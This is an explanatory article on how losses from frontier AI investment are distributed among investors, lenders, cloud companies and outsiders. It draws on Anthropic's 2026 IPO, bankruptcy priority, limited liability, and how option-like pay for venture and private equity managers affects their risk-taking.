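# Who bears the losses when frontier AI bets fail, and how that affects risk-taking

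## What can be lost in a frontier AI bet, and by whom

A frontier lab, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models run on very large numbers of specialized chips, in data centers that can cost billions of dollars each, and someone has to put up the money before anyone knows what the models will be able to do or what customers will pay for them. If the spending does not pay off, or a model does serious damage, the losses could fall on founders, fund managers, the pension funds and endowments that invest through them, cloud companies, lenders, taxpayers, and members of the public with no stake in the industry. The downside of the bet is the sum of all these losses.

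Economists have long argued that people take more risk when they share in the gains and others absorb part of the losses. Whether this applies to frontier AI depends first on contracts and law: who has put in money, on what terms, and who can collect from whom after a failure.

### The bet and its size

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on AI risks by independent researchers, that AI developers "are betting that computing power will remain important". The researchers think AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically. The same data centre could be a bargain or a write-off, depending on which happens.

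The commercial side is just as uncertain. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026 on computing and infrastructure for the research and development of future models, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving its customers, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). The article draws these figures from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned sale of shares to the public. Anthropic has also promised cloud companies at least $475 billion for future computing, or as much as $750 billion including chip leases, and it owes much of this no matter how little capacity it uses. Many of its customers, by contrast, can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

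Anthropic's revenue in that half-year was $16.28 billion. At that pace, the company would need more than fourteen years to earn $475 billion. The comparison is harsh, because revenue had grown by 1,300% in a year and the payments fall due over several years, but it shows how much the company's promises depend on future growth.

The hyperscalers, the very large cloud and internet companies that build data centers for AI, have much larger sums at stake. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the planned 2026 capital spending of the four largest (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta) at $720–740 billion, which is nearly three times the level of two years ago (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Their commitments for later years are larger still. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg count of commitments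 by Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which includes about $1.3 trillion in future leases, some of which run for 30 years, and $1.9 trillion in other orders. The count combines short-term orders with leases lasting decades and includes some items unrelated to data centers. It can't simply be added to the 2026 figure, because part of it will appear as capital spending in later years.

Small investors can now buy shares in a frontier AI lab directly. On November 19, 2026, Anthropic became the first major AI lab to list on a stock exchange. Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the offering raised a record $81 billion from 980 million shares at $83 each, and that the company ended its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion. Nearly all of the proceeds, about $79.4 billion, went to the company. Existing shareholders sold a little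 over 23 million shares, according to NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026), which comes to about $1.9 billion at the offer price.

### One dollar, from a pension fund to a data center

Before a lab goes public, much of its money comes from private funds. Suppose a pension fund commits one dollar to a venture capital fund, which is usually a limited partnership. The general partner is the firm that manages the fund and chooses its investments. The limited partners, such as the pension fund, supply most of the money and cannot lose more than they have committed. The general partner takes a small part of the dollar as a yearly fee and uses the rest to buy shares in a lab.

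Shares are equity, which means part-ownership of a company and a claim on whatever remains after it has paid its debts. Shareholders are not promised any payment, and their potential gain has no limit. Shares normally carry votes too, but a company can separate voting rights from economic rights. Anthropic, for example, has given its founders a special share with votes and no economic rights.

The lab then spends the dollar on computing from a cloud company, which uses it to pay for electricity, chips, rent and the interest on its own borrowing. The cloud company's lenders hold debt, which means the company owes them set payments on set dates in good years and bad. A lender earns nothing extra if the lab turns out to be worth trillions, but in exchange gets paid before the cloud company's shareholders.

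By this point the dollar has been spent. The pension fund has a claim on the venture fund, which has a claim on whatever the lab may one day be worth.

### Who collects first when a lab fails

Bankruptcy law sets the order in which claimants collect. Lenders with collateral come first, up to the value of that collateral. Next come the costs of the bankruptcy and certain wages and taxes. Unsecured creditors then share what is left in proportion to their claims. They include suppliers, bondholders without collateral, and people who have won court judgments against the company for injuries. A bankrupt company in the United States can generally abandon a long-term contract, which leaves the supplier with an unsecured claim for damages. Shareholders come last. Venture funds usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to recover their investment before common shareholders, such as founders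 and employees, receive anything. Preferred shares usually convert to common shares when a company goes public, after which an early venture fund has no priority over someone who bought on the first day of trading.

A hypothetical case shows how much each claimant's recovery depends on the order of repayment. A lab closes with $50 billion in assets to distribute, including chips worth more than the loan they secure.

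| Claimants, in order | Claim | Amount collected |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders with chips as collateral | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Unsecured creditors: bondholders, cloud companies, people with court judgments | $100 billion | $40 billion, or 40 cents on the dollar |
| Preferred shareholders, such as venture funds | $60 billion invested | Nothing |
| Common shareholders, such as founders and employees | Whatever remains | Nothing |

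The venture fund recovers nothing, so the pension fund loses its dollar. The general partner loses any of its own money that it invested and earns no share of profits on this investment, but it keeps the fees it has already collected. The cloud company loses 60 cents of every dollar the lab owed it and still has to pay its own lenders in full. For a company like Microsoft, which generated almost $183 billion in cash from its operations in its latest fiscal year, that would mean a bad year for shareholders. A smaller company that had borrowed heavily to serve a single lab might fail, and then its lenders would lose money too. Some companies appear at more than one point in the table. Amazon and Alphabet sell computing to Anthropic and also own part of it, so if it failed, they would lose both a customer and an investment.

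The unsecured creditors in the example are $60 billion short, and limited liability prevents them from collecting the difference from shareholders. Under this legal rule, a company's owners can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. Someone who bought one Anthropic share at $83 can lose at most $83, even if the company has promised others hundreds of billions of dollars. The rule lets millions of strangers own a company together, but it also means that other people bear any losses beyond what the shareholders invested.

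### Three kinds of downside

Investors bear the simplest losses. On October 30, 2026, the companies in the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology stocks, lost more than $1 trillion in market value. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) attributes the fall partly to alarm over AI spending and partly to a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. The loss fell on whoever owned the shares that day, including savers who hold them through retirement accounts. A recovery in prices could reverse this paper loss, and the shareholders had accepted the risk of it when they bought.

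Losses can also spread through the financial system to people who made no such choice. The standard example is the 2008 crisis. The economist Furman (2026) argues in *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* that falling American house prices alone would have caused only a bad slump in homebuilding, but they caused a financial crisis because banks and investors had turned mortgages into securities that were widely considered safe and used them as collateral for overnight loans. Some firms that held the risky assets had borrowed so much that their assets were worth 30 or 40 times their equity. At 30 times, a fall of little more than 3% in asset values wipes out the owners, and lenders who fear this stop lending. Workers who had no part in these decisions lost their jobs in the recession that followed.

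Furman thinks that an AI bust would probably hurt investors badly without causing a financial crisis like the one in 2008. The funds that make many of today's private loans carry about one dollar of debt for each dollar of their owners' money, so their assets would have to lose about half their value before their own lenders lost anything. Lenders to the weaker AI companies are also nervous and charge more for the risk, whereas lenders in 2006 believed that they held something safe. But he thinks the risk is growing. Capital spending used up about half of the cash that the five biggest AI spenders generated in 2024 and 95% over the latest four quarters. New borrowing paid for about 9% of that spending in 2024 and about a third in the year to mid-2026.

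External harm is damage to people who are not party to the investment and receive nothing for bearing the risk. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) gives the example of people in the Netherlands who had bought no shares but were wrongly flagged by a fraud-detection algorithm. That algorithm was not a frontier model. Frontier models raise a much wider range of concerns, which Bengio and colleagues sort into malicious use (such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and help with biological weapons), malfunctions, and systemic effects such as disruption of the labor market. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports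 that the company also warns that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

Chakravorti objects that the prospectus lists such harms only as risks to Anthropic and leaves out the damage to everyone else. He grants that a prospectus exists to inform investors, which makes the omission weak evidence about how much the company cares. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. But that duty gives those people no claim on the company's money, and under Delaware law they cannot sue to enforce the duty.

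Losses can move from one group to another after they occur. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement made the company, and so its investors, pay for harm claimed by copyright holders. Sellers notes that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover the settlement. A government rescue shifts investors' losses to taxpayers.

### When a risk is excessive

Risk-taking is excessive when someone takes more risk than they would choose after counting all the gains and losses to everyone affected. A bet can be very large or very likely to fail without being excessive in this sense.

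Suppose a project costs $100 million and has a one-in-ten chance of bringing in $2 billion, but otherwise brings in nothing. Its investors would lose everything nine times out of ten. The average return would still be $200 million, twice the cost, so investors who can spread their money over many such projects would be right to fund it. Its failure would not prove that they chose badly.

If the project also has a 1% chance of doing $15 billion of damage to outsiders, and the investors would pay for none of it, they still expect to gain $100 million. But the expected harm to outsiders is $150 million, so the project loses $50 million on average, counting everyone's gains and losses. Going ahead would be excessive risk-taking, even if the damage never happened.

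The total should also include gains to outsiders. If the same project would on average bring customers and patients $80 million of benefit beyond what they pay, the total rises to a gain of $30 million and the risk is again worth taking. Investors who capture only part of a technology's benefits can take too little risk as easily as too much. Dollar averages are also a crude guide when the possible loss is irreversible or too large for money to make up for. Some people would reject a small chance of such a loss even if the average outcome were a gain.

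Investors can also make bad bets simply by misjudging the odds. If they believe the chance of success is one in ten when it is really one in fifty, they will put $100 million into a project worth $40 million on average. If they bear the whole loss themselves, the way losses are divided did not cause the mistake. An AI bust could happen this way if people staking their own money honestly overestimated demand.

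## Why a share in gains without a share in losses rewards risk

Someone who judges the odds correctly may still choose a bet that loses money on average if other people bear enough of the loss. Economists compare this position to an option.

### The payoff of an option

A call option is the right, without the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price on a later date. Call the fixed price K and the eventual value of the thing V. If V ends up above K, the holder buys and gains the difference. If V ends up below K, the holder walks away. The payoff is

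max(0, V − K),

which means zero or V − K, whichever is larger. Above K the payoff rises one for one with V, and below K it stays at zero however far V falls.

Because of that floor, the holder benefits from uncertainty. Suppose K is 100 and V will be either 110 or 130 with equal probability. V averages 120 and the payoff averages 20. If V will instead be either 60 or 180, it still averages 120, but the payoff is either 0 or 80, which averages 40. The holder gains the full 50 by which the good outcome improved, but loses only 10 of the 50 by which the bad outcome worsened. A wider spread helps only if the lower value of V is below K. If V will be either 105 or 135, the average payoff is still 20.

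Pay is option-like if it has roughly this shape, even when it isn't called an option. In *Valuing Private Equity*, Sorensen, Wang and Yang (2013) compare carried interest, the general partner's share of a fund's profits, to a call option on the companies in the fund. Ignoring refinements, at the usual rate of 20% the general partner receives 0.2 × max(0, V − K), where K is the money invested and V is what the investments bring in.

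### How owners can gain at their lenders' expense

Limited liability gives shares in an indebted company the same payoff, with the debt in place of K. The table shows three projects open to a company that owes 100, each with two equally likely outcomes.

| Project | Company ends up worth | Average value | Owners receive on average | Lenders receive on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 110 or 130 | 120 | 20 | 100 |
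| Risky | 60 or 180 | 120 | 40 | 80 |
| Risky and wasteful | 40 or 180 | 110 | 40 | 70 |

Switching from the safe project to the risky one creates no value, but it transfers 20 from the lenders to the owners, which economists call risk-shifting. The wasteful project destroys 10 of value on average, yet the owners still prefer it to the safe one because they gain 20. The lenders lose 30, which covers both the owners' gain and the waste.

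Jensen and Meckling (1976) gave the classic analysis of this conflict. They observed that nobody would lend $100 million to a firm whose owner had put in $10,000, because the owner would have a strong incentive to pick projects with a huge payoff and a tiny chance of success. They compared the owner to someone playing poker with borrowed money who could lose only a small stake of their own.

In Jensen and Meckling's analysis, lenders can protect themselves by paying less for the company's debt. If they expect the wasteful project, they will pay only 70 for a promise of 100, ignoring interest. The owner then has 70 from the lenders and shares worth 40, or 110 in total. An owner who could convincingly promise the safe project would have 100 from the lenders and shares worth 20, or 120. The owner therefore bears the whole cost of the waste and would pay anything less than 10 to make the promise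 believable, for example by submitting to audits or agreeing to limits on further borrowing. But Jensen and Meckling thought lenders would almost have to manage the company themselves to rule out every risky move, so lenders who avoid overpaying may still be unable to stop the wasteful project.

### A cautious plan and a bold one

A fund manager can face the same temptation without any borrowing. Suppose investors put 100 into a fund and the manager receives 20% of any profit. A cautious plan returns 120 for certain. A bold plan has a 30% chance of returning 300 and otherwise returns nothing, so its average return is 90, less than the investors put in.

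The cautious plan makes a profit of 20, of which the manager receives 4. The bold plan has a 30% chance of making a profit of 200, of which the manager would receive 40, so the manager's share is worth 12 on average. The manager therefore expects three times as much from the worse plan, while the investors expect 116 from the cautious plan and only 78 from the bold one.

Co-investment, where the manager puts their own money into the fund, counteracts this incentive to take risks. Suppose the manager owns a fraction s of the 100 invested, keeps the full return on that share, and also takes 20% of the fund's whole profit. The cautious plan is then worth 4 + 120s to the manager, and the bold plan is worth 12 + 90s. The two are equal when s is 8/30, so a risk-neutral manager, one who cares only about the average outcome, prefers the cautious plan only if more than about 27% of the invested money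 is their own. If the manager takes the 20% only on other people's profits, the threshold falls to about 21%.

Managers usually have far less at stake. Axelson, Strömberg and Weisbach (2007), in *Why are Buyouts Levered?*, note that a typical fund requires its general partner to contribute 1% of the capital. With a 1% stake, the bold plan is still worth 12.9 to the manager, against 5.2 for the cautious one. Kouwenberg and Ziemba (2007), in *Incentives and risk taking in hedge funds*, studied managers who mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. They found that higher performance fees led these managers to take more risk, but the effect was much smaller once at least 30% of the fund was the manager's own money. This threshold is close to the example's 27% only by coincidence, since the example's figure would change with the odds of the bold plan.

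### The argument in four premises

The case that frontier AI companies take too much risk applies this reasoning to the people who run and finance them.

1. The people who decide how hard to push AI capabilities gain more from success than they lose from failure.
2. Claims of this kind move them toward riskier choices.
3. The people who bear the remaining losses can neither price those losses nor refuse them.
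4. The benefits those people receive do not make up for the losses.

Therefore AI companies take too much risk.

The first premise concerns shares of gains and losses, not dollar amounts. An investor with a 5% share of both might stand to gain 5% of a trillion dollars or lose 5% of ten billion, but would still rank a lab's choices by average payoff, just as a sole owner would. The distortion starts when someone's share of the gains is larger than their share of the losses, as with the manager who receives 20% of the gains and bears none of the losses.

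Leaving aside risks that companies take because they misjudge the odds, the conclusion depends on all four premises. Without the first, the temptation disappears, because a manager who owned the entire fund would compare 120 with 90 and choose the cautious plan. This premise may not hold for large companies. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that the major AI developers are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for the harm they cause. A company that can pay risks losing its own money, provided courts would make it pay.

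The second premise fails if people who share in gains but not losses choose cautiously anyway, perhaps because they fear ruin or care about something besides money. The third fails where the people at risk can set terms. Jensen and Meckling's lenders can charge for the risk, restrict the borrower or refuse to lend, which gives the owners a reason to be more careful. Some waste can remain where restrictions are hard to write. Bystanders have no contract that would let them do any of this. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models losses of this kind, where damage from misbehaving AI agents spreads beyond the firm that deployed them.

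If the fourth premise fails, the people who bear the losses gain more than they lose, and the deciders may even be taking too little risk. A technology can do outsiders far more good than harm overall while its makers still take too much risk, so the premise applies to the benefits and losses added by the last step. Suppose that releasing models quickly instead of at a moderate pace brings a lab's owners an extra 10, and brings outsiders an extra 5 of benefit and 30 of expected harm. The faster pace leaves owners and outsiders together 15 worse off, even if outsiders had already gained 200 from the moderate pace.

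If the expected harm had been 12, outsiders would still have lost 7 from the faster pace, but the owners' gain of 10 would have been larger. So a single large step is excessive only if outsiders' net loss exceeds the deciders' gain. This condition isn't needed when a lab can adjust its pace finely. The deciders then speed up until going slightly faster would gain them almost nothing, so if that last bit of speed causes outsiders any net harm, the pace is too fast.

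### When option-like pay makes people more careful

The second premise looks obvious in the example because the manager cares only about averages. Most people are risk-averse, meaning they would accept a somewhat lower average for more certainty. Given the manager's choice between 4 for certain and a 30% chance of 40, many people would take the 4.

Under the same contract, a manager with more wealth outside the fund may take a risk that a manager with less would avoid. Suppose the manager values every doubling of personal wealth equally and owns 1 outside the fund. The cautious plan leaves the manager with 5. The bold plan leaves 41 or, more probably, 1, which to this manager is about as good as a certain 3, so the cautious plan is better. If the manager instead owns 10 outside the fund, the cautious plan leaves 14 and the bold plan is about as good as a certain 16, so the bold plan is better.

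Carpenter (2000), in *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, modelled a risk-averse manager who can adjust a fund's risk continually until a fixed payday. The manager receives a fixed sum plus a fraction of max(0, V − K), where V is the fund's value and K is now a benchmark the fund has to beat. Carpenter found that the option sometimes leads the manager to take less risk than they would with their own money, and that giving them more options reduces that risk further.

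An option magnifies movements in the fund. If the fund is worth 200 and the benchmark is 100, a 10% fall in the fund cuts its excess over the benchmark from 100 to 80, so the manager's potential pay drops by 20%. A manager whose wealth consists largely of this option already carries a lot of risk and offsets it by running the fund more cautiously. When the fund is below the benchmark, the same contract encourages risk, because further losses cost the manager nothing and only a large gain pays. Carpenter found that the volatility the manager chooses rises without limit as the fund's value approaches zero.

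Carpenter's notes on the model, *Managerial Risk Incentives*, show that as payday moves further into the future, a manager with a standard form of risk aversion chooses nearly the same risk as they would with their own money. They also show that the manager's caution depends on being unable to hedge, meaning to make outside trades that cancel the option's risk. A manager who could in effect sell the option would make the fund as volatile as possible to maximize the option's value.

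*High-water marks* (Panageas and Westerfield, 2009) challenges this argument, concluding that option-like pay encourages risk-seeking only in combination with a finite horizon. It studies hedge fund managers who have no fixed end date and earn a performance fee only when the fund rises above its previous peak, or high-water mark. Even a risk-neutral manager does not take unlimited risk under these terms. A loss delays every future fee, because the fund must first climb back to its old peak, so the manager has something to protect despite sharing in no losses directly.

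For risk-averse managers with long horizons, the effect may be small and can go either way. In the standard model of investing, a person puts a fraction

(μ − r) / (γσ²)

of their wealth into a risky asset, where μ − r is its expected return above the safe interest rate, σ is its volatility, and γ measures the person's risk aversion. Doubling γ halves the risky investment. Guasoni and Obloj (2016), in *The Incentives of Hedge Fund Fees and High-Water Marks*, find that performance fees make managers behave as if their γ were closer to 1. *Robust Portfolios and Weak Incentives in Long-Run Investments* (2013) gives the formula as

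γ* = αγ + (1 − α),

where α is the fraction of profits left for investors, or 0.8 with a 20% fee. A fairly cautious manager with a γ of 2 behaves as if it were 1.8 and invests 11% more in the risky asset. A bolder manager with a γ of 0.5 behaves as if it were 0.6 and invests 17% less. Both changes are mild compared with the switch from a good plan to a bad one in the example, where the manager chooses once and never has to face the investors again.

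Drechsler (2010), in *Risk Choice Under High-Water Marks*, adds the possibility of dismissal to the model. If the fund falls far enough below its peak, investors fire the manager, who then takes their next-best opportunity. Managers who have poor alternatives, or whose investors dismiss them quickly, cut risk after losses to keep their jobs. Managers with good alternatives, or very patient investors, gamble to get back to the peak. Lan, Wang and Yang (2013), in *The Economics of Hedge Funds*, likewise find that a risk-neutral manager can become cautious after losses because a fund that closes pays no more fees.

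The models give opposite results for the management fee, which a manager receives every year regardless of profit. In Drechsler's model, a higher fee makes the manager more careful because dismissal would end it. In *Hedge fund fee structure and risk exposure*, a higher fee makes the manager less careful because it insures the manager against a bad year. In practice, the effect depends on whether poor results stop the fee. A fee that continues for years after a bad investment works more like the cushion of outside wealth in the example, although a firm that hopes to raise another fund still has future fees to lose.

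Together, these results support a narrower version of the second premise. Option-like pay is most likely to increase risk-taking when people are close to failure, have a short horizon, or can fall back on other wealth or a good next job. It is least likely to do so when they are already well ahead, have most of their wealth in the claim, cannot sell or hedge it, and expect to keep earning from it for a long time. For chief executives who receive stock options, Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, call the net effect theoretically ambiguous, so it has to be measured.

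These models also do not carry over easily to AI, because they describe managers who can reduce a fund's risk at any moment by selling some of its assets. A lab that has committed to buying computing for years ahead cannot cut its risk so easily, and its largest decisions are more like a single choice between a cautious and a bold plan than the daily adjustment of a portfolio. Venture funds are somewhere in between. Sorensen and colleagues note that private equity funds have ten-year maturities and hold assets that are hard to sell, so a general partner has a finite horizon for each fund and a longer one for the firm.

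### Paying the manager on the whole fund

Risk-taking also depends on how the manager's share is calculated. Suppose a fund makes two investments of 100 each, and the first has already earned a sure profit of 100. The manager can put the second 100 into the cautious plan or the bold one. If the manager receives 20% of the profit on each deal separately, a loss on the second deal doesn't reduce the 20 earned on the first, so the bold plan still pays the manager 12 on average, compared with 4 for the cautious plan.

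Now suppose the manager receives 20% of the fund's combined profit. With the cautious plan, the fund makes 120 and the manager receives 24. The bold plan has a 30% chance of making the fund 300 and the manager 60. If it fails, its loss wipes out the earlier profit and the manager receives nothing, so the bold plan is worth an average of 18 to the manager. The manager now prefers the cautious plan, despite having put in no money, because a failed deal would wipe out the manager's share of the earlier profit. In this example, any earlier profit above about 57 is enough to make the manager prefer the cautious plan.

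Axelson and colleagues build a formal model on this idea. A general partner finds one deal in each of two periods and can tell whether it is good or bad, but the investors cannot. A good deal always pays off, while a bad one usually fails and loses money on average. If the general partner has to raise money separately for each deal, they will pursue any deal investors will fund, even a bad one, because passing it up earns them nothing. If they raise a fund in advance and receive a share of its total profit, they have a reason to turn down a bad deal, since its losses would reduce their reward from good ones. Axelson and colleagues cite a legal history of the industry, which reports that many private equity funds of the 1970s and early 1980s paid carried interest deal by deal, then gradually abandoned the practice because it favored risky investments.

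The restraint disappears when there is no profit to protect. Axelson and colleagues write that a general partner who nears the end of a fund's life with money left and no good deals found has an incentive to "go for broke". In the example, if the first investment had returned only its 100, the bold plan would offer the manager 12 on average, compared with 4 under the cautious plan. If the first investment had lost all 100, the cautious plan would earn the manager nothing because it could not bring the fund back into profit, while the bold plan would still offer 6.

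Axelson and colleagues argue that funds can limit this danger by holding too little money to complete a deal alone. The general partner must then persuade a bank or another outside investor to supply the rest for each deal, and these outsiders refuse when conditions are poor. This check is weaker in a boom, when most deals look good. Outsiders will then finance the average deal without being able to tell which ones are bad, so some bad deals get funded.

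## How venture and buyout fund managers are paid

Private equity funds buy stakes in companies, mostly ones that are not publicly traded. Venture capital funds buy minority stakes in young companies. Buyout funds buy control of established companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money. Both pay their managers, called general partners, under much the same contract, which determines what the managers gain when investments succeed and lose when they fail.

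### The contract, from commitment to payout

Limited partners commit a sum when a fund opens, and the general partner calls for it in stages as it finds investments, mostly in the first five years of a partnership that usually lasts ten. The general partner also commits money of its own, typically 1% of the fund.

The management fee starts immediately. In *Do Private Equity Managers Earn Their Fees?*, Robinson and Sensoy (2012) examined 837 venture and buyout funds using one large investor's records. In 92% of them, the fee began as a percentage of all committed money, including money the general partner had not yet invested. Many contracts later lower the fee, either by cutting the percentage or by applying it only to the cost of investments the fund still holds. The fee comes out of the commitments, so an average venture fund has only about $82 of every $100 left to invest, according to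 Choi, Metrick and Yasuda (2011) in *A Model of Private Equity Fund Compensation*.

When the fund sells its investments, a typical contract divides the money in this order:

1. The limited partners recover what they paid in, including the part that went on fees.
2. They then receive a minimum return on it, called the hurdle rate, which is commonly 8% a year.
3. The general partner takes all or most of the next money until it has 20% of the profit paid out so far. This is the catch-up.
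4. The limited partners receive 80% of anything left and the general partner receives 20%.

The money the general partner receives in the last two steps is called carried interest, or carry. Many American venture funds have no hurdle. Phalippou (2025), in *The Trillion Dollar Bonus of Private Capital Fund Managers*, reports that the median hurdle among early-stage American funds was zero in the 2000s and 0.5% in the 2010s.

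Suppose limited partners pay in $100 at the start and the fund returns everything at the end of year five. With an 8% hurdle, the limited partners must receive $146.93 before the general partner receives any carry.

| Fund brings in | Carry with an 8% hurdle and full catch-up | Carry with no hurdle |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | $0 | $0 |
| $140 | $0 | $8 |
| $150 | $3.07 | $10 |
| $200 | $20 | $20 |

A hurdle with a full catch-up costs the general partner nothing if the fund does well, but it can reduce the general partner's pay if the fund is mediocre. It also makes the payoff very steep just above the hurdle, because every extra dollar between $146.93 and about $158.67 goes to the general partner.

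### Early carry and the clawback

Funds sell their companies one at a time over many years, so a general partner can collect carry on early successes before later investments fail. A clawback clause requires the general partner to return any excess carry when the fund ends.

How much managers may have to pay back depends on when the contract allows their first payment. The most common rule in venture funds is that limited partners must first recover everything they have paid in so far. A rule more generous to managers requires the fund to return only the cost of companies it has already sold or written off, plus a share of the fees, as long as the remaining companies are together worth enough, often 120% of their cost. The general partner supplies the estimates of their value. About a fifth of the venture funds in a 2007 industry survey used such a test.

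Choi and colleagues simulated both rules for a venture fund with $100 of commitments. Ignoring interest, the general partner kept an average of $8.49 in carry under either rule, after returning $0.14 under the common rule and $1.48 under the generous one. With interest at 5%, carry was worth $9.42 under the generous rule, which pays it earlier, and $8.67 under the common rule. Overstating the value of unsold companies by half added only another $0.09, because the clawback recovered most of the extra carry. A boom in AI valuations would help funds pass the test and pay carry early, but if a crash followed before the end of the fund, general partners would owe some of it back.

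### Venture funds and buyout funds

Venture and buyout funds differ more in their fees and investments than in their carry. The numbers of companies below are the medians that Choi and colleagues use in their model, and the contract terms come from Robinson and Sensoy. Present value is what the later payments are worth today.

| | Venture funds | Buyout funds |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in a typical fund | 25 | 11 |
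| Median starting fee | 2.5% a year | 2% a year |
| Average present value of all fees | 16.0% of commitments | 11.7% of commitments |
| Funds with 20% carry | 89% | 97% |
| General partner's average own stake | 1.8% | 2.4% |

Buyout managers also charge fees to the companies they buy. In the model, the transaction fee is 1.37% of the company's value at purchase, and the manager keeps half of it. Monitoring fees add another 2% over five years, and the manager keeps a fifth of that. These fees apply to the whole value of the company, including the part bought with debt, so more borrowing makes them larger relative to the fund's own investment.

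Buyout funds charge lower percentages but manage far more money. The average buyout fund in Robinson and Sensoy's data had $988 million of commitments, compared with $208 million for the average venture fund. Private investment in frontier labs is more like venture capital, because investors buy minority stakes in fast-growing companies.

### How much of the pay is fixed

A fund's contract shows roughly what the manager will receive in fees, but the value of the carry depends on how the investments turn out. Metrick and Yasuda (2010), in *The Economics of Private Equity Funds*, estimated both for 238 funds raised between 1993 and 2006. They simulated the value of each company in a fund rising and falling at random until the fund sold it, then applied the contract to the results and averaged the carry over many runs.

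They found that about two-thirds of managers' expected revenue was fixed. In their base case for a venture fund, the manager receives $16.14 in fees and $8.33 in carry, at present value, for each $100 committed. The fee estimate is close to the $16.01 average that Robinson and Sensoy calculated for a different set of venture funds. The carry estimate depends more on assumptions, including that managers add enough value for limited partners to break even after all fees. A less skilled manager would earn less carry but the same fees.

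In a $1 billion fund on these terms, the manager would expect $161.4 million in fees and $83.3 million in carry. If it co-invested 1%, it would put in $10 million. If every investment failed, the manager would lose that $10 million and receive no carry, but it would still have collected up to $161.4 million in fees, or $151.4 million more than it lost.

The firm has to pay salaries, rent and the cost of researching investments out of that money for ten years, so it isn't profit. The firm would also struggle to raise another fund. And if a fund charges fees only on investments it still holds, it could collect less after writing them off. Larger funds usually charge lower percentages, so $161.4 million is probably high for a venture fund of this size. But even fees worth only 10% of commitments would be ten times the manager's stake.

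The manager in this example would bear 1% of the fund's losses but receive almost 21% of any profit, made up of the 1% earned on its own money and a fifth of the profit on everyone else's. The first premise of the argument requires this gap, which exists even before counting the fees. The gap is only slightly narrower at the average venture manager's stake of 1.8%. The manager would need a stake of about 16% to lose as much from total failure as it collects in fees.

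### When one company dominates the fund

Carry is worth more to the manager when a fund's returns depend on fewer companies. Suppose a fund invests $100 in companies that each have a one-in-ten chance of returning 15 times the money and otherwise return nothing. Its average profit is $50 however it divides the money. If it puts everything into one company, 20% carry is worth $28 on average, because the manager receives $280 one time in ten and shares in none of the losses the rest of the time. If it divides the money equally among unrelated companies, the carry is worth about $17 with ten companies and about $13 with 25, because losses on some companies offset gains on others before the manager takes its share.

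The companies in a real fund tend to rise and fall together, so adding more of them spreads the risk less than in this example. Choi and colleagues varied the strength of this tendency in their model of a 25-company venture fund. The table gives the value of carry per $100 of commitments under the common payout rule.

| Change to the model | Value of carry |
|---|---|
| Base case: 50% correlation between companies, 90% annual volatility | $8.67 |
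| Correlation of 30% | $7.93 |
| Correlation of 70% | $9.42 |
| Volatility of 60% | $6.78 |
| Volatility of 120% | $9.55 |

A fund that owns 25 companies may be making something close to a single bet if they all depend on demand for AI. In the model, raising the correlation between the companies from 50% to 70% has a moderate effect, increasing the value of carry by about 9%. Raising volatility by a third increases it by about 10%.

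Choi and colleagues note that fund contracts often forbid putting a large part of the money into one company. One AI company can still come to dominate a fund if it grows much faster than the fund's other companies. In November 2026, at least four venture firms were in line to make ten or more times their investment in Anthropic, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go*.

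Suppose a $1 billion venture fund with no hurdle spends $180 million on fees, $100 million on shares in an AI lab and $720 million on other companies, which it eventually sells for what they cost. If the lab's shares rise tenfold to $1 billion, the fund has $1.72 billion and the manager's 20% carry is $144 million. If the shares then lose half their value, the carry falls to $44 million, a drop of almost 70%. Once the shares are worth less than $280 million, the carry is zero and the manager bears further losses only through its 1% stake. A manager therefore has much more to lose from a fall in AI valuations when its fund holds a large unsold gain than when the fund has made little profit.

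Very large successes also account for most of the profit in venture capital. Jackson and Strebulaev (2026), in *Human Capital in Venture Capital*, traced the careers of American venture capitalists and estimated the net profit on the investments credited to each. The top 1%, about 120 people, accounted for about 57% of roughly $1.2 trillion in profits, and the top 5% for about 90%. Only 38% of those who had made any investment were ever credited with a successful one. Most of these profits go to limited partners, so they do not measure what each person was paid.

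One success can also lead to others. Jackson and Strebulaev compared venture capitalists who narrowly made Forbes's annual top 100 list with those who narrowly missed it. Those who made the list had more successful investments over the next few years, mainly in new companies, which suggests that the publicity gave them access to better deals. A manager who backs a famous winner can therefore gain more than the carry on that one fund.

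### What a trillion dollars of carry shows about losses

If managers collect carry on successful funds and share little of the losses on failed ones, investors who hold many funds should pay more than 20% of their overall profit in carry. Suppose two funds each charge 20% carry, and one gains $100 while the other loses $50. The first manager receives $20 in carry and the second receives nothing. The investors' combined profit before carry is $50, so they pay 40% of it to the first manager.

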